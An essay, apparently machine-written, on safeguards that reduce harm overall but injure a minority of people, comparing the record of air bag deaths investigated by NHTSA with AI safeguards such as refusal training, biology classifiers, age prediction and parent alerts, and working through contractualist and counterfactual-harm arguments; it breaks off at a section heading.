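# AI safeguards that reduce harm overall but injure some users: evidence from air bags and from deployed AI

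## How a safeguard can help most people and harm a few

An air bag is a fabric cushion that inflates in a crash between a car's occupant and the steering wheel or dashboard. A 1991 US law required front air bags in passenger cars built after September 1, 1997, and in light trucks a year later. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, estimates that front air bags had saved 27,022 lives by mid-2008. According to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*, they also killed more than 290 people in minor to moderate crashes, and over 90% of the passengers killed were children and infants. Manufacturers redesigned the bags in 1998 and 1999. From the 2003 model year, they phased in advanced air bags, which switch off or inflate gently for a child or a person sitting too close.

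Ricardo Martinez, a physician who ran NHTSA from 1994 to 1999, recalls in the same document having to ask what to do when "life-saving equipment turns out to be life-taking". Developers of artificial intelligence also add safeguards, or measures meant to prevent harm, and some of these hurt people. For example, a chatbot that refuses to discuss poisons may frustrate a poisoner, but it may also turn away a parent whose toddler has just drunk something from under the sink. This raises the question of what developers should do, and what regulators should require, when a safeguard reduces harm overall but leaves some users worse off. Air bags are a useful comparison because NHTSA investigated the deaths crash by crash and tracked them for almost two decades, while the AI safeguards in use today have no record of that length.

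### Adding up benefits and harms

A short formula captures the pattern. Divide everyone whom the safeguard affects into groups. For each group, let *n* be the number of people, *b* the risk that the safeguard removes per person, and *h* the risk that it adds per person. Then

net benefit = Σ *n*(*b* − *h*)

where Σ means the sum over all the groups.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety device goes into cars carrying 900,000 adults and 100,000 children. It lowers each adult's risk of death by 5 in 100,000 and adds no new risk, so it saves 45 adults. It lowers each child's risk by 1 in 100,000 because it protects some children in severe crashes, but raises it by 4 in 100,000 because it strikes others as it opens. It therefore saves one child and kills four. The device saves a net 45 − 3 = 42 lives, but it raises each child's risk of death by 3 in 100,000.

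Averaged over the million people, the device lowers the risk of death by 4.2 in 100,000, but no one in the example gets exactly that reduction. The total also changes little when the risk to children changes, because they are only a tenth of the population. Their risk with the device could rise from 4 to 46 in 100,000 before the net benefit fell to zero. A positive total shows only that the device is better than no device. Switching it off for children alone would save 45 people instead of 42, so even someone who cares only about the total has a reason to look at the groups.

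The benefits and harms of an AI safeguard are harder to quantify than those of an air bag, for which investigators can count deaths. An AI safeguard may prevent a suicide, a cyberattack or nothing at all, and it may deprive people of an answer, some privacy or a companion. Combining these effects into a single number requires deciding how many refused questions matter as much as one prevented injury. The people an AI safeguard benefits and the people it harms can also overlap less than they do with air bags. An air bag protects and endangers people in the same seats, whereas a filter against bioweapons protects the general public and places most of the burden on people who work in biology.

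### The main AI safeguards

Most of these products are chatbots. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to write replies.

As one safeguard, developers train the model to refuse some requests and to handle others with care. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, does this partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards appropriate answers so that the model becomes more likely to give similar ones. The company judges what is appropriate from people's feedback and its own view of how Claude should behave. It also gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before every conversation on its website. Training can also cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless or legitimate requests. In Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm, its Claude 4.5 models of late 2025 refused at most 0.075% of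 harmless single messages, which Anthropic had written for the test. In longer conversations, which were harder, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%, but the score does not separate answers that were too cautious from answers that were too permissive.

A classifier is a smaller AI system, separate from the main model, that screens what users ask and what the model writes. Anthropic relies on classifiers for Claude Fable, its most capable generally available model, launched in June 2026. When a classifier detects a request about hacking or biology, for instance, a weaker Claude model answers instead, and the user sees a notice. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions on average.

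To build such a classifier, Anthropic's staff write rules for what it should block and allow, prepare training examples from those rules, and train and test the system on them. Errors can still occur in two ways. A false positive occurs when the safeguard acts on a person or request it was not meant for, and a false negative occurs when a dangerous request gets past it. Moving the boundary to catch more dangerous requests usually catches more harmless ones too, and only a classifier that tells the two apart better can reduce both errors at once. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Two months later it retrained the classifier and cut these switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Pogorelec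 (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports about 55% fewer blocks in early testing of November's Fable 5.2 than with version 5.1. Fewer blocks are good for users, but these percentages do not show how many of the remaining blocks hit harmless requests.

Claude.ai also uses a classifier to detect signs that a user may be thinking of suicide. When it finds them, a banner offers a helpline, a chat with a trained professional or resources for the user's country. Users may also see a link to what Anthropic calls a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for getting through moments when suicidal thoughts come up. Users can continue the conversation when the banner appears. The banner can also appear to a novelist, because Anthropic has the classifier flag fiction that centers on suicide or self-harm.

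Age limits once relied on the date of birth a user typed in. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, now also estimates age. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals including the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use the product and how long the account has existed. If the system predicts that a user is under 18, it automatically moves the account to a restricted version, even if the user gave an adult's date of birth. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes that version's tighter limits on subjects such as self-harm, violence and sexual content, its break reminders, and its prompts that steer students away from homework shortcuts. An adult misclassified as a minor can send a live selfie or a government identity document to Persona, an outside company, which checks the person's age and deletes the material within seven days.

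OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes how parents who link their accounts to a teenager's can receive alerts. Software looks for signs that the teenager may be considering self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews what it finds. If the reviewers see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless they have opted out. OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false alarms but considers that better than not alerting parents. In August 2026 it announced further alerts about eating disorders.

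Some companies go further and withdraw a feature. After several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by November 25, 2025. Until then, it capped their chats at two hours a day and lowered the cap in stages (Fortune, 2025). K-12 Dive, a trade publication on schools, quotes the company's concern about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly".

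The last main safeguard keeps a capability in the product but limits who may use it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Anthropic's two top models are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Organizations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos through verification programs. A security firm with access to Mythos can therefore get help with penetration testing (attacking a client's systems with permission to find weak points), while Fable's classifiers block the same request from an ordinary subscriber.

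### Three ways of being hurt

A safeguard can hurt someone by triggering when it shouldn't, as when ChatGPT mistakes an adult for a fifteen-year-old, or when a patient's question about a blood test result sets off a filter against bioweapons. Better accuracy would reduce these errors, and an appeal helps those whom the system still gets wrong. But an appeal can require an identity check. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes OpenAI's admission that these checks are "a privacy compromise for adults", one the company thinks worth making.

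A safeguard can work exactly as intended and still injure someone its designers did not have in mind, and making it more accurate does not help. Most of the children killed by air bags died this way. First-generation bags, made before the 1998 redesign, had to open with enough force to protect an unbelted adult man. NHTSA found that the people they killed had been in the path of the opening bag, either because they were seated there, like an infant in a rear-facing seat, or because hard braking had thrown them forward. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from industrial disasters, makes the general point that many accidents happen although every part of a system does what it should. An alert to parents could go wrong like this if a teenager is in distress because of their father. The software would detect the distress, the reviewer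 would confirm it, and the message would reach the father, leaving the teenager in more danger than before. A more accurate detector would only send that message more reliably, so OpenAI would need a different design to prevent the harm, such as another adult to contact.

A safeguard can also take away something people rely on. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil-society groups, writes that millions of people use chatbots as their main or only mental health support, and that many of them are undiagnosed or have never been in treatment. If a company stops its chatbot from having these conversations, it may protect the users they were harming but leave others with nobody to talk to. Those others need a substitute, which a more accurate or gentler safeguard would not provide.

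The biology classifier blocked some questions by mistake and others as a matter of policy. Both looked like excessive blocking from outside, but retraining could reduce only the mistakes. When Anthropic cut the blocks by 85% in August 2026, the change mainly helped clinicians and people asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Virologists and toxicologists gained much less. Anthropic regards their questions as dual-use, meaning that the same answer could help make a cure or a weapon, so it kept sending them to the weaker model. As a result, by the company's own account, Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research.

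Whether the policy harmed those biologists depends on what it is compared with. Counterfactual harm is harm measured against what would have happened to the same person without the safeguard. For a child in a car, that means the same crash in the same car with no air bag. For a virologist, it could mean Fable without the filter, and then the loss is large. But Anthropic says the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. Compared with that, the virologist lost little, since the weaker model was available either way. Developers have an obvious interest in using the second comparison, which is fair at launch but becomes less fair with each month the restriction stays in place.

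### Known groups and bad luck

In the invented example, the device killed four children. Suppose instead that it had killed four people at random from the whole million and had protected everyone equally. The total would still be 42 lives saved, but each person's risk of death would be lower by 4.2 in 100,000, so anyone asked beforehand would have had reason to want the device. The children in the original example had no such reason. Anyone with the figures could have predicted that the deaths would be among children, though not which children would die.

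Averages from AI companies can hide whether a safeguard affects every user occasionally or a few users constantly. Fewer than 5% of Fable sessions at launch set off a classifier. A rate of exactly 5% could mean that every user got the weaker model in one session out of twenty, or that one user in twenty got it every time. Anthropic had blocked nearly all of biology, so biologists were much closer to the second case, and the company knew this when it released the model. Errors in age prediction look more random because any adult might suffer one, but they may still affect some kinds of adults more than others. The software plausibly estimates a lower age for an adult who asks about school subjects in the late afternoon than for one who asks about mortgages. Only a count of the errors by type of user would show whether they are concentrated in this way.

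A harm can also move from one category to the other as evidence comes in. NHTSA confirmed the first death caused by an air bag in 1991 and the first death of a child in 1993. Its investigators then identified the people at risk as infants in rear-facing seats, short drivers who sat close to the wheel, and front passengers thrown forward by braking, especially unbelted children. The agency could then tell parents where to put a child seat and tell engineers which kinds of occupants to test for.

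## Moral and formal arguments: when does net benefit justify harm to a minority?

The device in the invented example saves 46 people and kills four children. Philosophers have argued about such trade-offs for decades, mostly using examples of vaccines, trapped miners and runaway trolleys. They disagree about whether benefits to some people can make up for harm to others, and about how much it matters that someone could have predicted who would be harmed.

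### Adding up harms and benefits

Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one with the greatest expected total well-being. By that standard, which gives every life equal weight, the device is better than no device. A regulator who kept it out of cars to spare four children would have to justify that decision to the families of the 46 people it would have saved.

Adding up benefits and harms also lets many small benefits outweigh one terrible harm. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, retells an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones, who works in a television transmitter room, is getting extremely painful electric shocks, and rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes. With enough viewers, the total favors leaving Jones where he is, although each viewer would miss only part of the match. Under partial aggregation, a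 compromise examined by the philosopher Tomi Francis, many fairly serious harms can together outweigh a more serious one, but no number of trivial harms can.

The Jones objection hardly applies to air bags, because they both prevent and cause deaths. It matters more for AI. If a filter irritates ten million people and prevents one poisoning, a utilitarian has to count the irritation, while a partial aggregator can ignore it. Both have to count the serious harm that could follow if the same filter refuses to help a parent whose toddler has swallowed something.

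### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

Some children are killed by the air bag itself, whereas adults who die in cars without air bags are killed by the crash. Many people think killing someone is worse than failing to save someone, and on that view four killings outweigh four rescues. But an absolute ban on causing deaths would rule out air bags, driving, and any vaccine with a rare fatal side effect. Anyone who holds a weaker version of the principle has to specify how many rescues justify one killing.

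Under the doctrine of double effect, it is wrong to intend an innocent person's death, either as a goal or as a means, but it can be permissible to cause the same death as a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* gives the example of a scarce drug that could save either one patient or five. A doctor may give it to the five, but may not withhold it from the one in order to transplant that patient's organs into the others. Air bags pass this test easily, because no adult's rescue depends on a child's death. But traditional versions of the doctrine also require the good to be in proportion to the harm, so the 46 must still be weighed against the four.

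Scanlon rejects the doctrine of double effect. Most people would divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track where it will hit one. They would also divert it if the side track looped back toward the five, so that only hitting the one person stops the trolley. In the loop case, that person's death is a means of saving the five, yet diverting the trolley still seems permissible. Scanlon grants that intentions help predict what someone will do next. A company that cuts off teenagers to avoid lawsuits imposes the same loss as one that does it to protect them, but it has less reason to look for a gentler method.

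### Objections from one person at a time

Under Scanlon's own theory, contractualism, a policy must be justifiable to each person. An act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, and an objection fails if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. On this view, Jones should be rescued because no single viewer has a complaint as strong as his.

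The ban on pooling different people's complaints can give strange results. *Justifiability to each person* (Parfit, 2003) argues against the ban, and the Encyclopedia draws an example from that discussion. Either one person will suffer agony for a hundred years, or a million people will each suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. If complaints are compared one by one, the lone sufferer has the strongest, so that person is spared and the million suffer. Contractualists can answer that a day's difference is too small to matter at that scale, so the complaints are equal and the number of people may decide the case.

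That answer would help a regulator defend air bags. The complaints of four people the bag kills balance those of four people it saves, and 42 others still have a complaint against going without it. But the complaints balance only if dying young, or being killed by the device, doesn't make a complaint stronger.

Ordinary risks are harder for contractualists. In another of the Encyclopedia's examples, Bob is walking a dog when a careful driver kills him in an accident that is nobody's fault. No other person gains as much from the convenience of driving as Bob lost, and in a large city such accidents will always kill someone, so the theory seems to forbid driving. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that the problem is general. Many contractualist principles turn out to be forms of aggregation, and the rest would rule out all action if people applied them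 to everyday risks.

### When everyone's prospects improve

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, proposes judging a policy by each person's prospects beforehand (ex ante), not by what happens to each person (ex post). Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out the argument and then criticizes it.

In a thought experiment, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. Vaccine 1 saves them all but leaves each with one paralyzed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about a thousand will die. If we judge complaints by outcomes, a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralyzed leg, which favors Vaccine 1.

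Suppose there is only one child, Ann. Rüger scores full health at 10, death at 0 and life with a paralyzed leg at 8. Vaccine 1 gives Ann 8 for certain, and Vaccine 2 gives her an expected 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would pick Vaccine 2. Each of a million children faces the same prospects as Ann, so Vaccine 2 is best for each of them. Officials could truthfully tell every family, including those whose child died, that they had done what was best for that child given what they knew. They would not have to add one child's gain to another's loss. This reasoning relies on the ex ante Pareto principle, which says that we should choose an option if it gives every person higher expected utility than any alternative.

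An air bag that killed at random would also pass, since it would lower everyone's risk. The argument does not extend to Frick's third vaccine, which fully protects 999,000 children but is certain to fail for 1,000 others whom doctors have already identified by their genes. The expected number of deaths is the same as with Vaccine 2, but nobody can tell those 1,000 children that this vaccine was in their interest. Children in front of first-generation air bags were not certain to die, since most would never be in a serious crash. Still, in the invented example the air bag raises every child's risk by 3 in 100,000, so a parent thinking only of a child in the front seat would refuse it. These children also have a complaint that Frick's 1,000 lack, because the air bag kills children, whereas the vaccine only fails to save them.

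This does not give the children a veto, because without the device each adult forgoes a reduction in risk of 5 in 100,000. Someone who compares complaints one by one, as contractualists do, would find the adult's stronger than the child's and keep the device. But the child's complaint can be the stronger one if years of life are counted. A child who dies might lose 75 years and an adult 40, which makes the child's expected loss larger (3 × 75 = 225 years per 100,000, against 5 × 40 = 200). The child's complaint is also stronger if a killing counts more than about 1.7 times as much as a failure to save.

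A better design changes the comparison much more. If engineers can build a switch that turns the bag off for children, adults keep all their protection, and the strongest remaining complaint is about cost or delay, which a child's added risk of death easily outweighs. The children's objection is therefore strongest against a manufacturer that could have built the switch and did not.

### Growing up, the back seat and consent

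A defender of the device could reply that children become adults. If the invented figures are yearly risks, and childhood lasts 12 years and adulthood 50, the device adds 36 in 100,000 to a person's risk of death in childhood and removes 250 in 100,000 in adulthood. Over a whole life, the device lowers everyone's risk of death, so Frick's argument seems to apply again. We can't reject this reply on the ground that the children who die never reach adulthood, because the unlucky children under Vaccine 2 don't either.

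The reply also fails because a person's protection at forty does not depend on the danger they faced at four. A child who was five in 1995 turned 18 in 2008, when manufacturers had been phasing in advanced air bags for several years, so the bags that protect them as an adult are mostly the later ones. First-generation bags might still count as a necessary step toward better ones, but that would excuse the risk only until someone could build a safer version. And although a sixteen-year-old with a restricted ChatGPT account will turn 18, some groups never outgrow the danger, such as short drivers and virologists who ask about viruses.

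Another reply is that parents could put children in the back seat. Scanlon's account of responsibility gives this some support. In one of his examples, city officials have to dig up hazardous waste, and they warn everyone to stay indoors. One resident climbs over the barriers out of curiosity and damages her lungs. Scanlon thinks the officials have not wronged her, because they gave her a fair chance to avoid the harm. A warning label gives parents a chance too, and those who ignore it bear some of the blame, but a four-year-old killed by the air bag had no choice to make. The reply also works only if the car has a back seat and someone has already discovered the danger.

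Actual consent would be a stronger justification than either reply, and an adult who knows the risks can give it. But if a public safeguard needed everyone's consent, any one person could block it. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who gains nothing from air travel and loses an arm to debris from a passing plane. Jeb never agreed to the flights. A contractualist can say that he has reason to accept small risks in general, because he benefits from living among people who are free to pursue their own goals, but having a reason to agree does not amount to consent.

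Endörfer thinks the flights can continue if Jeb receives compensation, and sees compensation as a weak point in Frick's view. If a one-in-a-million risk reduces Jeb's complaint to a millionth of its strength, it seems to reduce the compensation as well, which Endörfer calls callous.

Consent works best for safeguards that protect only the user, such as a helpline banner, which an adult could reasonably waive. A virologist cannot waive a filter against bioweapons, because it protects everybody else. At most, a company can offer the virologist access in exchange for accepting identity checks and supervision.

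### Priority for the worst off

Some philosophers object to Frick's principle even when everyone's prospects improve. *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) describes a stranger who can treat two children who are about to go blind. One medicine leaves both with a considerable impairment, scored at 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The other fully restores one child's sight, chosen by chance, and leaves the other at 0.65. The second medicine has the higher expected value for each child, 0.825 against 0.8.

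Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve would still choose the first medicine. They imagine guardians who already know how the gamble will turn out. Whichever of Adam and Bill is going to lose, his guardian objects, and the stranger should side with him because he will be the worse off of the two. The stranger can therefore tell in advance what would be right with full information, and should do that now. The argument depends on giving extra weight to whoever ends up worst off, but Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve do not claim that a gain to that person, however small, always outweighs losses to others.

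This priority gives little guidance on air bags, since people die with or without them. A child who dies is worse off than an adult who dies in the sense of having had less life. But the device in the example saves 45 adults and causes three extra child deaths, so a child's death would have to count more than 15 times as much as an adult's for having no device to be the better choice. The priority matters more when a company removes a chatbot feature. People whose main or only mental health support is a chatbot are probably already worse off than the average user, and they have the most to lose. But the users whom the chatbot was harming may be just as badly off, so the company would need to know how badly off both groups are.

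### Identified and statistical victims

People tend to do more for identified victims, whom the decision-maker can pick out beforehand, than for statistical victims, whose deaths are predicted without knowing who will die. Frick thinks this is sometimes right. Rüger recounts the case of a trapped miner, Jones, whose rescue would use up money that could instead pay for safety work. That work would cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, saving two lives on average. Frick would still rescue Jones, who faces certain death, because the safety work would reduce each other miner's risk by only two percentage points. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, and Frick concedes that ex ante contractualism, the view behind this reasoning, then goes too far and must be combined with other principles.

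Rüger mainly objects that this makes ignorance matter too much. A villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of thick glass. You must choose whether the villain shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants would survive with permanent scars. If you can see Zeta in the ordinary box, contractualism favors saving Zeta. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has, as far as you know, a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Shooting at the ordinary box then gives every hostage better prospects than shooting at the others (9.62 against 9.52 on Rüger's ten-point scale), so Frick's principle favors it. Rüger sees no reason why making the glass opaque should change which option is favored.

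If ignorance made a policy easier to justify, I think a company could more easily justify a safeguard such as a filter by never checking which users it blocks. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve rule this out by holding that a decision-maker who can easily find out who would lose ought to do so.

Steuwer instead draws the line at whether the victim's fate is already fixed. Suppose a dust cloud will kill the one Californian who has a certain genetic trait. Nobody knows who has the trait, but that person already faces certain death, so their complaint counts in full. If a truly random wheel picks the victim instead, each of 40 million Californians can complain only of a tiny risk. Steuwer accepts that imposing the second kind of risk can be permissible even though someone is sure to die, a conclusion critics find hard to believe.

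OpenAI's alerts to parents resemble the dust cloud. A teenager whose father is causing the distress is already in danger from any alert sent to the father, whether or not OpenAI knows the family. A reviewer might also learn about the father from the conversation. The Encyclopedia reports that many people would let ambulances speed, knowing that a few pedestrians will die, but would still let a driver brake for a pedestrian in the road. By the same reasoning, a general policy of alerts may be acceptable even if sending an alert to this father is not.

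### A formal measure of harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the distinction between harming and failing to help into a formula. Let *U* be how well a person fares after an action, and *U*₀ how well the same person would have fared under a default, such as no treatment. Then

harm = E[max(0, *U*₀ − *U*)]

where E means the average over everything that could happen. The "max" keeps only the cases in which the person ends up worse off, so one patient's recovery cannot cancel another's death. Benefit is the same formula with *U* and *U*₀ swapped, and benefit minus harm equals the ordinary change in expected well-being.

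Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so survival is the same. Half of the patients whom Treatment 2 kills would have lived without it, so its harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, while Treatment 1's is zero. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1, which survival rates cannot explain.

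The same method applies to safety devices. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people would die without a device. Device A saves 40 of them and kills nobody. Device B saves 60 but kills 20 others who would have lived. Sixty people die with either device, but only B harms anyone.

A harm-averse decision-maker, as Richens and colleagues define one, subtracts an extra penalty of λ for each unit of harm. The score is then lives saved minus (1 + λ) times lives taken. A scores 40 and B scores 60 − 20(1 + λ), or 40 − 20λ, so A scores higher for any λ above zero. The two devices leave equal numbers dead, so choosing A causes no extra deaths. If B improves, still choosing A means more people die, as the last row shows for λ = 1, where each life taken counts twice.

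| Device | Saved | Killed | Total deaths | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| A | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Improved B | 75 | 20 | 45 | 35 |

The rule still picks A over the improved B, and 15 more people die as a result. In general, it will give up up to 20λ lives to avoid the 20 killings. With λ above 2, it would reject B even if B saved all 100 people, and 60 people would die instead of 20. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) notes that when the outcome is death, more people will generally die under a counterfactual rule, and calls this perhaps the most serious problem for policymakers. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, add that people who accept counterfactual reasoning and people who reject it will make the same decisions in uncontroversial settings.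 The choice between A and the improved B is not one of those settings.

Avoiding harm sometimes requires giving up very little benefit. Richens and colleagues applied their formula to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole and found that a somewhat lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the benefit by 2%.

A regulator could also set a limit on harm instead of a penalty. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a harm rate as the share of people whom an action leaves worse off even though it is better on average. Compared with no device, B has a harm rate of 2%. If all 20 victims were among a group of 100 children, the children's rate would be 20%. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies a limit to software that helps experts make predictions. The software causes harm when an expert who would have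 been right alone makes a wrong prediction with its help, and the user chooses how much harm to allow on average.

Richens and colleagues' formula counts the harm a device causes, while Frick's argument depends on how risk is distributed. If B's victims are random, both devices cut everyone's risk of death from 10% to 6%, so Frick has no reason to prefer A. Richens and colleagues do, because B itself kills some people. If the victims are all children, Frick's argument no longer justifies B, but B's overall harm score stays the same. A regulator who cares about both the amount of harm and who suffers it therefore has to calculate harm separately for each group.

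The answer also depends on the default, as it did for the virologist and the biology filter. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm differently but also measures it against a default. It describes a hospital whose scanning software is more accurate overall than human doctors but misses one patient's operable tumor, and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with what a doctor would have found, while the hospital compares it with what its best available policy could have achieved. Beckers and colleagues welcome such disputes because their definition shows what the two sides disagree about.

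The default can reverse the choice between the devices. Suppose B is already in every car, and a regulator considers replacing it with A. At least 20 people whom B would have saved would die, and the 20 whom B would have killed would live. Measured against B, the replacement harms people and does no net good, so a harm-averse regulator keeps B, even though the same rule would have led the regulator to reject it before launch. Making an air bag gentler raises this problem because some adults may lose protection they already had.

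A trial would count 60 deaths with device A and 60 with device B, so only knowing how each person died could distinguish the two. Air bag investigators could learn this when a child died in a crash too mild to have been fatal otherwise, but a chatbot's refusal rarely leaves such clear evidence.

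## What laboratory tests foresaw and crash investigations found

An air bag has to fill before the person it protects has moved. In *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags*, a report for NHTSA, Kahane (2006) explains the timing using the example of a car that hits a rigid wall at 30 mph. For about the first 50 milliseconds, the front of the car crumples while the cabin and the people in it continue forward at almost full speed. The cabin stops over the next 50 to 75 milliseconds. Anyone without a seat belt keeps going and hits the steering wheel or dashboard at close to 30 mph.

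The bag inflates during those first 50 milliseconds. Sensors register the sudden slowing, and a control unit fires a chemical propellant or opens a cylinder of compressed gas. The gas fills the folded bag and pushes it out through doors in the steering wheel or dashboard. The person then sinks into the bag and slows gradually as their body squeezes the gas out through vents.

A fully inflated air bag needs enough pressure to stop an adult's chest, so the pressure has to be much higher while the bag is still folded. Anyone touching the doors covering the bag when they burst open, or within about two or three inches of them, takes the force of the bag at this early stage. A body against the doors also blocks the bag, and fabric that does escape can wrap around the face and neck. A person sitting back in the seat meets the bag a few hundredths of a second later, when it has become a soft cushion.

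Hard braking can pull a person forward with a force equal to their own weight. Adults brace themselves with their feet, but most small children can't reach the floor. Kahane notes that a driver who leans over to adjust the radio can also end up too close to the air bag.

### Why the bag was so powerful

In the early 1980s, fewer than 15% of people wore seat belts, and most of those who died in crashes were unbelted. A belt absorbs part of the body's energy. Without one, the bag has to absorb more and may have to start inflating sooner. Federal rules therefore required cars to pass 30 mph crashes into a rigid barrier with both belted and unbelted dummies in the front seats. The Mercatus Center (1998), a research center that commented on NHTSA's later proposals, pointed out that the tests were based on a man of average size. Cars had been getting smaller since 1973, and a small car stops more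 abruptly in a barrier test, so its bag had to fill even faster.

By 1996, belt use had reached 61%, which weakened but did not eliminate the case for such a forceful bag. NHTSA's *The Safety Problem*, an analysis from late 1996, estimated that the existing bags would save 3,016 people a year if every car and light truck had them, and that 2,177 of those people (72%) would be unbelted. A gentler bag might put some of them at risk to protect children, many of whom were also unbelted.

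### What the early tests predicted

Engineers knew about the danger to children two decades before NHTSA confirmed its first child death. In *Airbag Effects on the Out-of-Position Child*, Patrick and Nyquist (1972) tested baboons of about a child's weight in five positions and found a risk of injury to the head and internal organs. *Special Problems and Considerations in the Development of Air Cushion Restraint Systems* (Klove and Oglesby, 1972) listed child-size and out-of-position occupants among the problems with General Motors' system. Adult volunteers did much better in *Human Volunteer Testing of GM Air Cushions* (Smith, Hurite and colleagues, 1972). The researchers slowed the inflation after early tests, and in the simulated crashes that followed, the volunteers had nothing worse than bruises, scrapes and blisters.

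In *Possible Effects of Airbag Inflation on a Standing Child* (1974), Aldman, Andersson and Saxmark observed that the US standard covered only a normally seated adult. To represent children aged three to six, they hung anesthetized pigs weighing 14 to 15 kg in front of a dashboard, 10 to 15 cm from the air bag's opening. They judged this the most dangerous distance because the bag is already moving but still small. Some tests used a stationary car, and others used a sled that simulated the mildest crash that would set off the bag, with a change in speed of 17.5 mph. The researchers scored each animal's injuries from 0 (none) to 6 (fatal).

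| What the bag did | Animals | Average injury score |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated straight ahead | 6 | 5.3 |
| Veered up or down | 6 | 4.7 |
| Veered to one side | 8 | 2.75 |
| Did not deploy | 4 | 4.0 |

A direct hit was usually critical or fatal. But the 20 animals that faced an inflating bag had an average score of 4.1, almost the same as the four that went through the simulated crash without a bag. The stationary tests are clearer evidence that the bag itself caused injuries, because those animals were hurt without a crash. The averages alone could have suggested that a child standing at the dashboard would be badly hurt with or without a bag, but they are only a rough guide because there were so few animals and the bag's path was hard to reproduce.

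Aldman and colleagues also strapped four pigs into rear-facing child seats and put them through simulated crashes, three of the pigs at 30 mph. No air bag inflated in those tests, and all four pigs were unhurt. The same kind of seat later turned out to be the most dangerous place in the car when it was in front of an air bag.

General Motors put air bags in roughly 10,000 cars in the mid-1970s, and one of the air bags killed a month-old baby who had been lying unbelted on the front seat and slid forward when the driver braked. NHTSA's count of air bag deaths starts in 1990, so it does not include this death.

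In 1980, NHTSA weighed the risks to small children against the likely benefits and concluded that "on balance" air bags would give them substantial protection. Kahane writes that the analyses of the 1970s and 1980s encouraged the same optimism about almost every group except infants. Some supporters of air bags shared this optimism. A photograph published by Science Serving Society, a traffic safety website, shows the consumer advocate Ralph Nader demonstrating an air bag simulator on an unbelted three-year-old at a 1977 press conference.

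The optimism came partly from overestimating the bags' benefit. NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984) forecast that an air bag alone would cut an unbelted person's risk of death by 20% to 40%. *Fatality Reduction by Air Bags* (Kahane, 1996) measured the effect in real crashes and found a 13% reduction for unbelted drivers, so it would take less harm to cancel out the benefit than the forecast implied.

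The engineering literature continued to discuss the risk to children. *Air Bags for Small Cars* (Morris, 1985) discussed technical options for protecting an out-of-position child. In 1991, when passenger air bags were starting to appear in large numbers, NHTSA warned parents never to put a rear-facing infant seat in front of one, but the warning did not cover older children. As late as May 1995, an NHTSA press release said air bags offered "excellent supplemental protection" to most children. That October, the agency began its wider campaign to move children to the back seat.

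So several teams of engineers had predicted how children would die, but how many would die was much harder to foresee. A test can show what a bag does to a child a few inches away, but not how often a child will be there when it opens. That depended on how many parents would seat a child in front, how many of those children would be unbelted, and how often the driver would brake before a crash. NHTSA could have treated this uncertainty as a reason to collect evidence on children before passenger bags became common, but it mostly found out from the crashes.

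### Two ways of recording deaths

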